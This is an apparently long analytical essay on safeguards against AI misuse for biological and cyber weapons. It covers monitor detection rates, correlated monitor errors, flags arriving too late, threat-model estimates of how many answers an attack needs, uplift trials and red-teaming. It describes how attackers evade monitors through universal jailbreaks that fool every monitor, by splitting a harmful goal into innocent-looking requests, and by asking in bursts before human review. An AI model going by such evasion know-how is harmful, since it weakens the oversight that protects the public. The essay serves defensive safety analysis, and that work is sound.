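Suppose that half of all attackers have a jailbreak the monitors never detect, and that the monitors flag 10% of the other half's requests. The average detection rate is then 5%. After 100 requests, the developer has caught almost everyone in the second half and nobody in the first, or about 50% of attackers. It would have caught 99.4% if the monitors had flagged 5% of every attacker's requests. For a given average detection rate, any variation between attackers lowers the share the developer catches.

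OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 performed much better on average than in the worst case. On difficult test sets, it caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples. If each request had an independent 80.6% chance of being caught, more than 99% of attackers would be caught within three requests. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and some of them worked throughout long tasks. The institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks they reported. Even so, a monitor's average score on a test set is the wrong number to put into the formula for an attacker who has had time to search for a jailbreak.

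Greenblatt's answer is to use several different monitors and make it hard to practise against them. Some might see only the request and others only the answer, and the developer might run a random selection of them on each request to save money. Suppose there are twenty monitors, one chosen at random checks each request, and a jailbreak fools nineteen of them. The attacker then faces a 5% risk of being caught on each request, as the formula assumes. Bans stop the attacker from learning by trial and error which monitor the jailbreak fails to fool. But if the jailbreak fools all twenty, the risk is zero however many requests the attacker makes.

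The plan needs monitors that make different mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges together were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a second judge made by retraining the same base model from a different random starting point added only about a tenth as much as an independent judge would. None of these judges was looking for misuse, and nobody was trying to fool them, whereas an attacker would look for the mistakes that monitors share. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their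 failures less alike, which should help, though the company gives no figure for how much.

A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing whole attempts. Redwood Research proposes that teams of biology and AI experts each try to make about 50 varied hazardous requests. A team succeeds if its chance of being caught is not very high. Such a test will reveal a jailbreak that works every time if a team finds it. Several teams are enough to expose a bad system, but showing a 99% catch rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent attempts, all of them caught.

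### Flags that come too late

The formula also counts a flag on the last request as a success. This is fair if the monitors block that request immediately, but if the answer is sent before a reviewer checks the flag, the attacker already has everything they need.

Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day and human review takes two days. Flags on the last six requests come too late. If causing harm takes 30 requests, the developer has 24 chances to catch the attacker in time instead of 30, and the per-request detection rate needed to catch 99% of attackers rises from 14% to 17%. If causing harm takes 10 requests, only four chances remain and the required rate rises from 37% to 68%. An attacker who can make every request in one afternoon will finish before any review is complete. A late flag is still useful when the developer knows who the user is, because building a weapon takes time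 and the police may intervene before it is finished.

Greenblatt suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for review, which stops the answers before reviewers make a final decision. OpenAI has a comparable rule for monitoring its own models during training and testing. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority flag is false. At three requests a day, an hour's delay would do the developer almost no harm. But pausing customers that quickly would interrupt many innocent ones.

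Flags can also come late because the early requests look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between an AI agent's first harmful commitment and when it carries out the attacker's goal. Every monitor tested did poorly on this measure when the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking pieces, even though some were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. If an attack takes 30 requests but only the last five look suspicious, the developer has five chances to flag the user, and needs to flag each suspicious request with a probability of 60%.

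### When hundreds of people try

Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each attacker, the developer may miss some if there are many. With 200 attackers, it should expect about one to collect the hundred answers without being caught, and the chance that at least one does is 70%, though an attack may still fail after that. For a 99% chance of stopping all 200, the monitors would have to flag 9.4% of hazardous requests instead of 5%. If harm took only 10 requests, they would have to flag 63%.

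Redwood Research replies that the developer would have warning of this. The post suggests requiring the developer to either shut off access or make the monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more human review, if more than three FBI investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the model are open at once.

The rule works well if the draws are independent. If the attackers came one after another, the chance that anyone got through before the developer caught the fourth attacker would be only about 2%. If all 200 started on the same day, their first requests alone would produce about ten flags, and the developer would be warned almost immediately, as long as reviewers and investigators acted quickly.

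The rule fails if the attackers share a jailbreak that the monitors miss. The developer then catches nobody, opens no investigations, and has no reason to tighten anything. Its records would look the same if nobody were attempting an attack, so a developer using this rule also has to keep searching for jailbreaks itself.

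## What threat modelling says about how many requests harm would take

A developer's chance of catching an attacker in time depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. Nobody can run an experiment in which novices build a real weapon, so developers estimate this number through threat modelling. For biological weapons, the published figures range from one answer to thousands.

### From a path to a count

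A threat modeller begins by choosing an actor and a path to harm. Clymer and colleagues describe narrowing a broad category, such as cyber offence, to something specific, such as writing a computer virus, using tests of what the AI model can do. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest finding candidate threats by asking experts, studying past incidents, reading existing lists of risks and looking at what worries policymakers. They point out that nobody can assess a threat they haven't thought of. Any estimate of how many requests harm would take could therefore be too high, because the modeller might have overlooked an easier path that takes fewer.

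The modeller then splits the path into stages and estimates where the actor would get stuck and how many answers they would need to continue. In the bakery example, making the wedding cake might have four stages: planning, baking, assembling and decorating. If the caller gets stuck three times in each stage and needs two answers each time, they need 24 answers in total. If the baking and decorating both go wrong and the caller has to repeat them with fresh questions, the total rises to 36. But if the staff dictate a complete guide to each stage, four answers are enough.

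The number of requests needed to cause harm depends on how much information each answer contains, and it will probably fall as models improve. It also depends on whether the modeller assumes a typical user or a quick learner who seldom gets stuck. The estimate should assume the quick learner, because it is meant to be the minimum number of requests that would suffice.

How the difficulty is spread across the stages matters even more. Suppose a path has five stages and a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is about 0.2%. Help that raises the chance to 60% at one stage only doubles this, while the same help at every stage raises it to 8%, so this novice needs answers throughout. Now suppose the novice has a 90% chance at four of the stages and a 10% chance at the other. Raising the chance at the hard stage to 60% increases the chance of completing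 the path from 7% to 39%. A few good answers at that stage could then be most of what the novice needs. Greenblatt thinks the choice between assuming a lot of advice and assuming a little probably depends on what the hard steps are.

Experts disagree about the hard steps, partly because they disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this as one reason why the company is unsure how much its models would help a real attacker. If tacit knowledge matters a great deal, a novice in the laboratory will either need many rounds of troubleshooting or fail regardless of the model's help. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the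 complex chemical syntheses needed to make an explosive. Making an explosive differs from producing a pathogen, and the case doesn't show how many answers an attacker would need. But it makes it risky for a developer to assume that the number is high just because laboratory work is hard to learn from text.

### The published estimates

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects that a non-expert with a basic scientific or technical background would need "dozens of queries" over weeks, if not months. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and others, and drew on a Frontier Model Forum expert workshop. It keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders don't know which stages the experts considered or how many answers they assigned to each.

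Redwood Research assumes a much higher number for biological weapons, at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. It has in mind a small team without top experts that gets stuck while trying to manufacture a weapon, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo perhaps did. Greenblatt expects such a team to need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, with some back-and-forth, because a model is unlikely to give a useful answer to a question as broad as how to build a weapon. The argument is reasonable, but Greenblatt disclaims expertise in biosecurity and does not break the estimate down by stage.

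A footnote to the same post describes the rival view, which Greenblatt doubts, that between 1 and 30 requests would be dangerous. On this view, a model helps by occasionally giving an excellent answer, such as a very good high-level idea, or by acting as a far better search engine that finds the ideal source online.

| Source | Estimate | Assumed attacker | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dozens, over weeks or months | Non-expert | Consultation with outside experts; details unpublished |
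| Redwood Research | At least hundreds, possibly thousands | Small team without top experts | General reasoning about how models help |
| Rival view that Redwood Research describes | 1 to 30 | Not specified | A few excellent answers might be enough |
| Clymer and colleagues | 3 a day | Lone novice | Illustration only |

Some of these figures agree more than they seem to, because three answers a day adds up to dozens over two weeks and hundreds over three months. But the daily figure is only an illustration, so the agreement isn't evidence for either total.

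A developer also cannot get the useful rate by dividing Anthropic's total by the number of days, because that gives an average and the useful rate is a maximum. Twenty-four answers over twelve weeks average one every three and a half days, while 96 answers over four weeks average more than three a day. But a novice who asks nothing for a week while waiting for a result might make good use of six answers on the day the work goes wrong.

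Monitors must be much more sensitive if harm takes dozens of requests than if it takes hundreds. To catch 99% of attackers, they must flag about 12% of hazardous requests if harm takes 36 of them, but only 1.5% if it takes 300. A developer that designed its monitors for 300 requests would catch only 42% of attackers if 36 were enough. Even "dozens" is not a conservative bound, because it is the number Anthropic expects a non-expert to need rather than the minimum that could be enough.

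### A single session of planning

Anthropic has some doubt about its estimate because a non-expert might get a detailed plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out alone. In 2025 the company "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis, reasoning that anyone with weeks or months to spend on a weapon is far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from a brief interaction.

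This reason is weaker than it appears, because a single session could be enough to be dangerous even if sustained advice would help more. Attackers may also not choose the most helpful option, since someone who knows that every request risks getting them caught has a good reason to ask for a plan and then stop.

Excluding short sessions also makes jailbreaks that work only some of the time seem less serious. In 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A novice who needs help throughout a 60-day project would then have a working jailbreak on at most 6 to 12 of those days, while one who needs only a single session could wait for the next such day. By February 2026 Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in the preceding six months or more, which was better than its forecast, although fixing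 the jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

Real users work in both ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with its weaker models over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including its central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. Anthropic does not claim that either user intended harm. Both were working scientists, and a novice might not have been able to use what they received. Still, the hour-long session shows that a current model can quickly produce a long and detailed research plan, which makes the excluded threat harder to dismiss than it was in May 2025.

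Anthropic has since used the same assumption to judge how serious a real failure was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that this was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the reasoning is that meaningful help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction rather than a handful of exchanges.

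But the contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each, so one of them could have spread thirty hazardous questions over thirty short conversations. Anthropic's review of the transcripts is better evidence. A model checked every message the contractors had sent. Staff then set aside flagged transcripts from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing, read all 62 that remained, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

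### Cybercrime and the total across all users

For cybercrime, Redwood Research counts requests across all users. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't vastly better than them does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, and the damage grows with the amount of work it does for criminals. Greenblatt suggests that to keep the damage below $100 million, a developer might need to prevent more than 100,000 cybercrime requests from being answered. That implies an average of $1,000 of damage per request, though the post gives no data for the figure.

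Suppose a model gives ten people ten hazardous answers each. If a biological attack takes thirty answers, none of them has enough. If each answer leads to $1,000 of cybercrime, the damage is $100,000 however the hundred answers are divided. A per-user limit can therefore prevent the biological attack, but it limits the cybercrime only if the developer also knows how many criminals there are. If each criminal used the full limit of ten answers, 10,000 criminals would reach Greenblatt's total and 50,000 would reach five times that total.

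Greenblatt therefore proposes that the developer estimate the total number of cybercrime requests and the damage they cause, and introduce stricter measures, such as identity checks, if the damage reaches a certain level. Banning individual users would still help, but less than in biology, because a developer may be unable to require a passport from everyone who uses its main model.

That reasoning dates from January 2024, and AI agents have since made individual users far more dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used a coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month, with demands of up to $500,000. If every victim had paid $500,000, that one user would have taken $8.5 million. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried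 out attacks directly or coordinated them. In one operation, agents took about 34 hours to do nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens spanning over 40 corporate customers' systems.

A developer therefore has to watch individual cybercriminals as well as the total. One request to an agent can replace hundreds of questions, so the number of systems attacked or actions the agent takes would indicate the damage better than the number of requests.

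Some cyberattacks are also closer to the biological case. Disabling a power grid is one large harm that may require success at a series of stages, so estimating a total number of requests sufficient to cause the harm makes more sense there than for routine fraud.

### Making expert judgement more rigorous

Structured elicitation breaks the question of how many answers an attack would take into narrower ones that every expert will understand in the same way, because asking for the total directly invites a guess. For instance, out of 100 novices who each spend three months on a given path, how many would succeed with ten answers, with thirty, and with a hundred? The experts first reply separately, giving a range as well as a best estimate, and then compare their reasons and revise. Their replies form a curve that shows how the chance of success rises with the number of answers. The sufficient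 total is the number at which that chance reaches a level the developer considers dangerous.

The experts may still disagree widely, and how the developer combines their estimates can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose three experts estimate that harm would take 10, 30 and 300 hazardous requests. The mean is 113, the median is 30, and a cautious developer might use 10. If monitors flag 5% of hazardous requests, a developer who used the mean would expect to catch 99.7% of attackers. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the developer should expect to catch 73%, because the monitors would miss most attackers if the true number were 10.

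Quantitative risk models avoid this mistake by carrying the whole range of estimates through the calculation. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers describe a scenario, split the attack into tactics with a chance of success for each, and estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how those estimates would change for a model with given scores on capability tests. Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible risks instead of one figure. The method has no factor for the number of answers an attacker receives, so a developer would have to add one to estimate how many answers are enough to cause harm.

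*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study of nine cyberattacks described earlier, applies a procedure of this kind. It represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. The researchers also use language models to produce some of the estimates, which makes it practical to fill in a large risk model, and they compare the results with estimates from human experts. Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because a language model has probably learned from the same literature the experts have read.

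A Bayesian network also shows how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a few answers are enough for a dangerous attack and a 70% chance that it takes dozens. A trial then finds that people who had one session with a model did about as well on a harmless substitute task as people who had weeks of help. Say that this result had a 60% chance of occurring if a few answers are enough and a 10% chance if dozens are needed. The probability that a few answers are enough becomes:

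(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

The arithmetic is sound, but the 60% and the 10% are judgements about how well the substitute task represents the real one. If the result had been equally likely either way, the trial would not have changed the estimate. The network makes these judgements explicit, so critics can dispute them, but it cannot show whether they are right.

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks because many companies' thresholds for cyber risk rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence. They demonstrate the approach on phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. Phishing is common, so a modeller can compare estimates with what criminals do. Goldstein and Sastry divide evidence about misuse into whether a system can do something harmful, how well it does it, and whether people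 use it that way in practice. All three kinds exist for cybercrime, although criminals hide what they do and investigators see only part of it. Modellers have no evidence from practice for AI-assisted biological attacks by novices.

The absence of attacks is little evidence of how many answers would be enough to carry one out, because nobody knows how many people have tried. Even if investigators knew of twenty independent attempts with AI help, all of which had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. They would also need to know how many answers each person had received to say anything about how many are enough.

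Anthropic concluded in 2025 that nobody could base a figure for this risk on solid real-world statistics, so it adopted a largely qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative even when the uncertainty is large, so that a developer can tell when it is getting close to one. For the number of requests, a range is more defensible than a single figure or none. A developer can check whether its safeguards would be adequate if 10 answers were enough to cause harm, and again for 30 and 300. If they are adequate only at 300, its case for release depends on the assumption that harm would take about that many answers, and no biosecurity expert has publicly defended that assumption by counting the stages and the answers each would take.

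## What capability tests and uplift trials show about how much help is needed

Experts who estimate how many AI answers an attack would take have to guess how much help one answer contains and what a novice can do with it. Researchers can test the first guess with capability evaluations, which show how much one answer can provide, and the second with uplift studies, which show how access to many answers affects what a person can do. Neither method has yet measured how many answers a novice needs, but the results make some estimates harder to defend.

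### How much one answer can deliver

Experts use capability evaluations to help estimate the success curve for novices who have an unrestricted assistant. They look at a model's scores and judge how much it would help a novice complete each stage. If the model gets most questions about a stage wrong, they estimate that the novice's chance of completing it is about the same as with a search engine, and if it answers as well as a specialist, they raise that estimate.

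*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing part of this judgement with a regression, which would predict uplift from a weighted sum of a model's test scores. Researchers would fit the weights to past uplift studies and run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. This could save months of work on each model. But fitting the weights takes many comparable studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues complain that companies have used incompatible tasks and grading.

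A novice also needs fewer answers when the answers are better. Suppose an attempt has 24 sticking points, and at each one the novice keeps asking until an answer works. If 30% of answers work, the novice needs 80 requests on average. If 80% work, the average falls to 30, and if each working answer also settles three sticking points, it falls to ten.

Success rates can change this much from one model to the next. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, a set of cyberattack scenarios, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. If all the scenarios were equally hard, a user would need an average of 3.7 attempts per success with the older model and 1.7 with the newer one. The scenarios surely vary in difficulty, though, and where a model lacks a necessary skill, even unlimited attempts may not be enough.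 In another of Irregular's test suites, neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

A better model can at first increase the number of requests a novice makes, because the novice starts asking about stages that the earlier model couldn't help with. Further improvement then reduces the number of requests a novice needs. A developer that applies an estimate from an old model to a much better one therefore risks overestimating that number and setting the limit too high.

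The useful rate may fall too, which would weaken safeguards that work by delaying attackers. In the earlier worked example, a novice needed two hours to get round the safeguards for each answer and wanted three answers per day of progress, so 140 working days yielded 80 days of progress. If one answer from a new model replaces three, but still takes two hours to get, the novice spends two hours on evasion per day of progress instead of six, and the same 140 days yield 112 days of progress.

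In biology, models have improved quickly on tests of knowledge. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic said that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company said that the evidence for its current models is no longer certain and "we cannot make that same assurance".

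Anthropic's May 2025 estimate of "dozens of queries" concerns non-experts. A trained biologist gets stuck less often and may want help with only one hard step, so far fewer queries could be enough. Anthropic aimed its safeguards on older models mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, but on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 it restricts a wide range of research questions that could serve good or bad ends. A developer that restricts such questions needs a separate estimate for experts, and no developer appears to have published one.

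### When one request starts a whole operation

Counting requests makes sense when each one can be answered in a page or two, but an AI agent can do hours of skilled work on a single request.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute told each model only to take administrative control of the network's research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The median cost was $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the fastest cost about $50. If the agent acted once every twenty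 seconds, a median run involved about 2,800 actions, which a system that counts requests would have recorded as a single request.

The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than the institute had intended. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result doesn't show that a novice with $168 could break into a well-run company.

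The amount of work one request covers can vary. The AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through one of its earlier simulated networks, which takes 32 steps. Someone who asked a chatbot about each step would make at least 32 requests, whereas an agent that can do the whole job needs one.

In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", which means a single request is enough. The second is that it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra is at the Critical level, though most of the evidence it described concerns the second condition.

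A developer could limit the hours of expert work on hazardous tasks that each user receives, rather than the number of requests. The AI Security Institute measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need for it, and a developer could use the same scale. Unlike a limit on requests, this limit would not loosen as models improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimate, from February 2026, that the length of cyber task models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace it grows about sixfold in a year, so three requests a day could give a user six times as much expert work as a year earlier. However, the institute calls such measurements inexact, and a user can disguise a large task by splitting it into small ones.

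Actions are easier to count, but stealing one password may matter more than listing files a hundred times, and a more capable agent wastes fewer actions.

Computation is the easiest to measure, since developers already charge for it, but a fixed limit allows more as models become more efficient. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median cost per success was $429, about two and a half times that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a spending cap just low enough to stop a typical run by the older model would let the newer one finish twice. A low cap would also stop ordinary programmers whose agents run for hours. The price itself doesn't keep many attackers out either. The most that Clymer and colleagues' novice can spend, $30,000, would pay for 178 runs at the newer model's median cost.

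The best unit for measuring help depends on the kind of use. For laboratory biology, a developer can still sensibly count answered requests, as long as the length of each answer is limited. For agents, a developer would do better to base enforcement on flagged actions and to estimate, in hours of expert work, how much help would be enough for misuse.

### Trials with novices

Early trials found little benefit from AI. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment in which plans for biological attacks did not differ significantly between people with AI help and people with only the internet. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, which had eight participants and used fairly basic procedures, Claude gave no visible benefit, and everyone did surprisingly well. By 2025, however, people who spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored much higher with an unrestricted Claude 4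 model than people with only the internet, and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of this kind that also tested a jailbreak. Its 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and they had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. Participants using the model without safeguards did significantly better than everyone else. Those using the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave them three days instead of two to make up for technical problems.

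Clymer and colleagues' model treats an answer obtained through a jailbreak as equal to an unrestricted answer that arrives late. In this trial the answers seem to have been worse, since people could use the jailbreak for three days and gained nothing measurable. A developer who counted each of those answers in full would overestimate the risk. Overestimating is the safer error, because Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may not degrade a model so much. The trial also had only eight people in each group. With groups that small, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak.

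Researchers published larger trials in early 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models of mid-2025 raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, a little more than triple. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts without AI help on three of the four problem sets the experts had attempted.

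The researchers also put many of the questions directly to the models. On a set about molecular biology techniques, a model alone scored 49%, while novices who could question several models for up to an hour and a half scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with models did better, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone. For some self-contained problems, then, a single request that passes on the question can help more than a long conversation. An estimate of how many requests are enough, if based on how novices usually behave, would be too high for a novice who has learned to ask plainly, although in a real attempt the novice would not be given a well-written question to pass on.

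On one long virology task, novices scored 53% with the models and 58% without them. Everyone had received the key scientific paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the help a model gives may be in finding the right source, which can take a single answer. That would support the view, which Redwood Research doubts, that between 1 and 30 requests could be dangerous. But this is weak evidence, because it is one result from about fifteen people and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

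*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

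Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. The models seem to have helped somewhat with parts of the work. People with models succeeded at growing cells 69% of the time, compared with 55% for those without, and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every procedure. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They attribute the modest benefit partly to novices' difficulty in judging answers and knowing what to ask next. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people with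 models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

The UK government has been more confident that models help. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The laboratory trial supports this for growing cells at best, and not for the workflow as a whole. But the models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

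They also reported that people with models sent an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which makes about 850 messages each. Clymer and colleagues' illustrative figure for the useful rate is three useful answers a day. Not all 23 messages would count towards that rate, because many would be harmless even in a real attempt (how to hold a pipette, for instance) and others would not help. But if more than about one message in eight was useful and would have been hazardous in work on a dangerous virus, three a day is too low. Researchers could check this by sorting the chat logs. They should also look at the busiest users, since the useful rate is a maximum and 23 is an average.

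### What randomising access leaves out

Researchers in these trials varied who had access to a model, or what kind of access they had, but mostly let people ask as much as they liked. The trials therefore measure the effect of having a model, but they cannot show how much the tenth answer adds to the first nine, or whether the last 800 of those 850 messages made any difference.

Comparing heavy users with light ones does not solve the problem, because people choose how much to ask, and those whose work is going badly have the most reason to ask more. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks (about a fiftieth of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median run on Zero Energy), and heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimate is also imprecise, compatible with anything from a 29% reduction in the odds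 of success to a near tripling. The result therefore gives little support to Clymer and colleagues' assumption that answers beyond a certain rate bring no real benefit.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to tracking how the benefit built up by having participants record their best answer so far every half hour. On most of the problem sets, scores rose over time for people with models and hardly changed for the others. The researchers' system also logged most messages, so they could use the two records to see how scores changed as messages accumulated. People's choices would still affect the result, but the analysis would compare each person with themselves. The researchers did limit one tool, which writes detailed research reports, to one request an hour. Everyone with models had the same limit, so the study can't show what a different one would have done. No published uplift study appears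 to have varied the number of requests.

### A trial with capped access

A trial could vary the number directly. Researchers would give everyone the same harmless task and the same eight weeks, and randomly assign how many answers each person may have from a model without safeguards. The allowances might look like this:

| Answers allowed | What the group would help to show |
|---|---|
| None, internet only | How well people do without a model |
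| 10, at any time | Whether a few good answers are enough |
| 30, at any time | Whether dozens are enough |
| 100, at any time | Whether people keep benefiting beyond dozens |
| 100, at most 3 a day | Whether a daily limit makes the same hundred answers less useful |
| Unlimited | How much benefit remains beyond a hundred |

The smallest allowance that puts people dangerously far ahead of the internet-only group is an estimate of the sufficient total. Comparing the two groups with a hundred answers tests the useful rate. If people limited to three a day do as well as people who can ask at any time, a novice gains little from asking faster, at least on this task. If they do worse, attackers can benefit from asking in bursts or stockpiling answers, and the developer needs a higher figure for the useful rate.

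Researchers would have to limit the length of messages and answers, or participants with ten requests would put ten questions in each. They would also have to tell participants their allowance at the start. Someone with only ten answers will save them for the worst problems, as would an attacker who fears detection, so ten rationed answers are probably more useful than the first ten an unrestricted user asks for. Researchers cannot measure this difference from the chat logs of existing trials.

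The trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants, depending on how it measured success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. If researchers counted only completed workflows, they would need about 530 people per group, or more than 3,000 in all, to detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate that Hong and colleagues found without models. A score for how far each person got would be more sensitive. Researchers would then need about 105 people per group, or 630 in all, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. That is still roughly four times as many as took part in the laboratory trial.

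A cheaper first step would be a computer-based trial in which the same people solve many short problems, with a different number of answers from a model allowed each time, such as none, one, three or ten. Each person's results could then be compared across these limits. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with ten of their participants, who alternated between working with and without models. The trial would show how quickly the benefit of more answers levels off within one problem, but not over a project lasting months.

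A small trial could easily find that people given ten answers did not do significantly better than people given none, even if ten answers were unsafe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a bound the researchers set in advance. A developer should treat an allowance as harmless only if it passes such a test.

Even then, the result would apply to a substitute task and to one model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, for example, that performance on a substitute should predict more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could leave almost three-quarters unexplained in a result that might decide whether a developer releases a model. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial as models improved. They could save money by repeating only the groups with the smallest allowances, because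 better answers would probably make the most difference to people who can have only a few.

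## What red-teaming shows about the cost of each answered request

Uplift trials measure how much answers help someone who can get them freely. To find out how much time safeguards add to each answer, developers use red-teaming, which means asking people to attack the safeguards. Anthropic's published tests suggest that a skilled person needs tens of hours to find a jailbreak that works on most hazardous questions, if they find one at all. It is much less clear how much time safeguards add to a later answer, such as the thirtieth.

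### From requests to a curve

Threat-modelling experts first write a set of hazardous requests. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the requests cover each stage of the path to harm in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the requests, or they might tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder ones, provided it trains the safeguards to refuse them as thoroughly as the real ones.

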